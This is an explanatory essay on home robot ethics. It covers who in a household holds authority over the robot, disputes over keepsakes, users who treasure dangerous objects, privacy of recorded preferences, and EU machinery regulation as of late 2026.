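JEEVES gives the mother authority over both service and protection. She can reasonably decide who may have her wine, but the judges doubted that the robot should rely on her for everything. In Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021), one judge asked what would happen if she were drunk and made the wrong decision. Another asked whether the robot should give the mother's gun to the daughter if an armed thief broke in. The team had designed it to give the gun only to the mother. That rule seems right, because a robot that made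 an exception would have to recognise a burglary reliably, and a mistake could put a loaded gun in a teenager's hands during a family row.

A member of the team pointed out that the baby will grow up, so some objects will stop being hazardous. The judges also imagined the daughter wanting a small piece of jewellery while the baby and the dog are in the room. JEEVES would presumably refuse, although it could wait until the baby and the dog had left.

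The Open Roboethics initiative polled 172 people, mostly in the United States, about the design. Around 43% thought it handled the ethical problems effectively, and about 60% disliked its assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. More respondents seemed to value privacy than physical safety, although the team had made preventing harm its first priority. Robohub suggests that people may not believe a home robot can hurt them, or may have been thinking of news about data breaches.

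Either explanation would make the result a poor reason to reduce the robot's minimum protection against injury. As with the importance sliders, people's answers about what matters more depend on the range of harms they imagine. Someone comparing a bruise with a leaked video of their bedroom can sensibly put privacy first, but might answer differently if the robot were carrying a pan of boiling oil past a baby.

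### One person's keepsake and another's clutter

A poll respondent asked what JEEVES would do with two parents who disagree. Suppose Maria's partner, Daniel, moves in and wants the chipped mug gone. If the planner added up everyone's points, it would keep the mug, because his 10 points for a clear shelf are fewer than her 300. But Daniel could enter 400 next time, and Maria could reply with 500, so adding up what people declare rewards whoever exaggerates most. Even honest figures are hard to add, because a point may mean something different to each of them.

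It would be better for the owner to decide whether an object is thrown away, given away or repaired, and for the people who share a room to decide together where it stands. Daniel could then have the mug moved from the living room to Maria's desk, but he could not have it binned. If Maria owns 400 keepsakes, he could still insist on his share of the shelves. For things they own jointly, the robot should need both of them to agree before it throws anything out. This favours whoever wants to keep things, but keeping an object can be reversed later, unlike throwing it out.

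People can be attached to objects they don't own. Daniel may own the armchair Maria's father used to sit in. She has no right to forbid him to sell it, but her attachment is a reason for the robot to tell her before the buyer arrives, unless Daniel has asked it to keep the sale private.

An owner may also be away. If Maria's niece leaves for university, the robot shouldn't take her silence about a box of school things as permission to throw it out. It can send her a photograph and store the box until she answers. Her parents may reasonably set a deadline, but they should tell her about it themselves.

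If an owner dies, the robot should immediately stop disposing of that person's things. If Maria and her brother both want their late father's mug, whoever handles the estate has to decide who gets it. Until then, the robot can treat the father's settings as information about what he treasured, but it should no longer follow them as commands. If one setting was "shred my letters if I die", the robot should report it and leave the letters alone, because the family can still shred them later.

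### A user who treasures something dangerous

Maria's aunt has dementia and treasures her late husband's paraffin heater, which she sometimes lights at night. A neighbour keeps newspapers stacked against his cooker. He has hoarding disorder, a psychiatric condition that makes it persistently hard to part with possessions, whatever their worth. A robot would guard the heater and the newspapers if it considered only what these users value, and would take them away if it considered only safety.

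The robot and its helpers can often remove the danger and keep the object. A relative can drain the heater and take out its wick so that the aunt can still have it beside her chair. The robot can move the neighbour's newspapers away from the cooker and clear a path to the door without throwing any out. These solutions respect the owner's attachment even if nobody else understands it. Moving the newspapers may still distress the neighbour, since their arrangement can matter as much as the papers themselves, so someone he trusts should talk to him first.

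Other cases allow no such compromise, for example when the treasured object is a loaded gun or rotten food. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that put a person's inferred needs before their stated preferences, and describes this as a particular risk in dementia care. Its example is a diabetic user who wants to eat many ice lollies. The paper recommends that designers work out such cases beforehand with users, specialists and ethicists, because a robot that keeps overruling someone leaves that person feeling controlled rather than supported.

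The robot shouldn't decide that its user is no longer competent. An eccentric collector and a person with hoarding disorder may look much the same through its cameras. Doctors, relatives or a court have to make that judgement, and they may find that the aunt can decide about her mugs but not about the heater. An adult who understands the danger is allowed to take risks with their own safety, but a fire in a flat can kill the neighbours, who haven't accepted the risk. Whatever the user's state of mind, the robot can refuse to light the heater or to add another newspaper to the pile by the cooker, because the safety floor applies to the robot's own actions.

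Asking repeatedly can also go wrong. Suppose the robot asks the aunt every week whether it can get rid of the heater, and she would refuse nine times out of ten. If her answers are independent, the chance that she says yes at least once in ten weeks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A robot that acts on the first yes would therefore probably get rid of something she wants to keep. Requiring a yes three weeks in a row would reduce that chance to below 1%. Before doing anything irreversible, the robot should also check with whoever is responsible for her care.

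Maria could leave instructions while she is well, such as "if I ever become confused, let my sister decide about the cooker, but never take the mug". These would be useful evidence, but people are bad at predicting their future preferences. She may come to find the mug frightening, so her sister should be able to change that instruction.

### The record of what someone loves

A robot that protects keepsakes stores a list of what its user loves, where each thing is and perhaps why it matters. A vindictive former partner might use the list to target something a burglar would ignore, such as a chipped mug. A company could also use it to aim advertisements at people in mourning.

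Andriella and colleagues argue that the distinctive threat to privacy comes less from the raw data than from what the robot infers by combining it. Maria may have agreed to a camera but not to the robot recording that she is still grieving. They want robots to disclose what they infer as well as what they record, and to let users contest the inferences and delete the data. They also observe that a robot's behaviour can reveal information. If Paul sees the robot go slowly round one chipped mug, he can guess that it matters to Maria. A robot that took the same care with everything on the shelf would reveal less but work more slowly.

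The robot will record guests who never agreed to it, and Andriella and colleagues leave open who should be able to delete the recordings. They also ask how to keep one user's data private from another in the same household. If Maria keeps a box of letters from an old boyfriend, the robot should be able to tell Daniel that it leaves the box alone and keep the reason private.

A user's reason for a rule is useful to the robot, but it is often the most revealing part of the record. The robot could keep Maria's rule, "ask before discarding anything of my father's", and delete the conversation in which she explained why.

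Robots also need to forget, because people's preferences change. Andriella and colleagues recommend selective forgetting and updating, so that the robot doesn't keep acting on preferences the user no longer has. For keepsakes, forgetting too soon is usually worse than remembering too long. If the robot forgets that Maria likes her towels folded, she gets a creased towel, but if it forgets to protect the mug, the mug may end up in the bin. The robot can therefore forget habits after some months without fresh evidence, but it should keep protecting an object until Maria withdraws the protection or the object has left the home for good. If the robot notices her treating the mug carelessly, it should ask her about it rather than lower the mug's value without telling her.

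She must also be able to delete the whole record. The robot should then treat her things as unknown rather than worthless, and go back to leaving doubtful objects alone. If she sells the robot, her data and anything the robot learned from it should be deleted too. Andriella and colleagues warn that a model fitted to one person carries its assumptions over to the next. After her death, the list might help her family find what she treasured, or it might reveal something she had kept from them. She should decide, while she still can, whether they may see it.

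### What the law fixes in late 2026

Users in the European Union will soon have some legal limits on what they can set. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026). Until then, a 2006 directive remains in force.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of a machine's safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the operator nor the machine, even while it is learning, may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. Setting Paul's protection to 0.1 would very likely be such a change. A machine that learns must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Most machines need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, so Maria could not set the robot to finish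 the job regardless of what anyone did.

The regulation gives the mug much less protection. Its aims include protecting domestic animals and property "where appropriate", but it defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. Breaking a keepsake does not meet that definition, so the law mostly leaves the protection of keepsakes to the user's own settings. The regulation also limits what a robot can forget, because machines that learn must keep data on their software's safety decisions for a year, although only to show the authorities that they comply.

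It is unclear which household robots the regulation covers. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's separate rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, but doesn't define "household appliance". A robot vacuum cleaner seems to be one. The maker of a humanoid robot that folds laundry could argue that its product is one too.

The EU's AI Act would have added requirements on matters such as data quality and bias. But in May 2026, lawmakers removed machinery and its AI safety components from the act's directly applicable high-risk rules, as *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Ståhl and Romani, who write for Europe's trade unions, fear the new requirements will be weaker. In the meantime, manufacturers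 can follow technical standards, including ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots. But Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the law leaves out.
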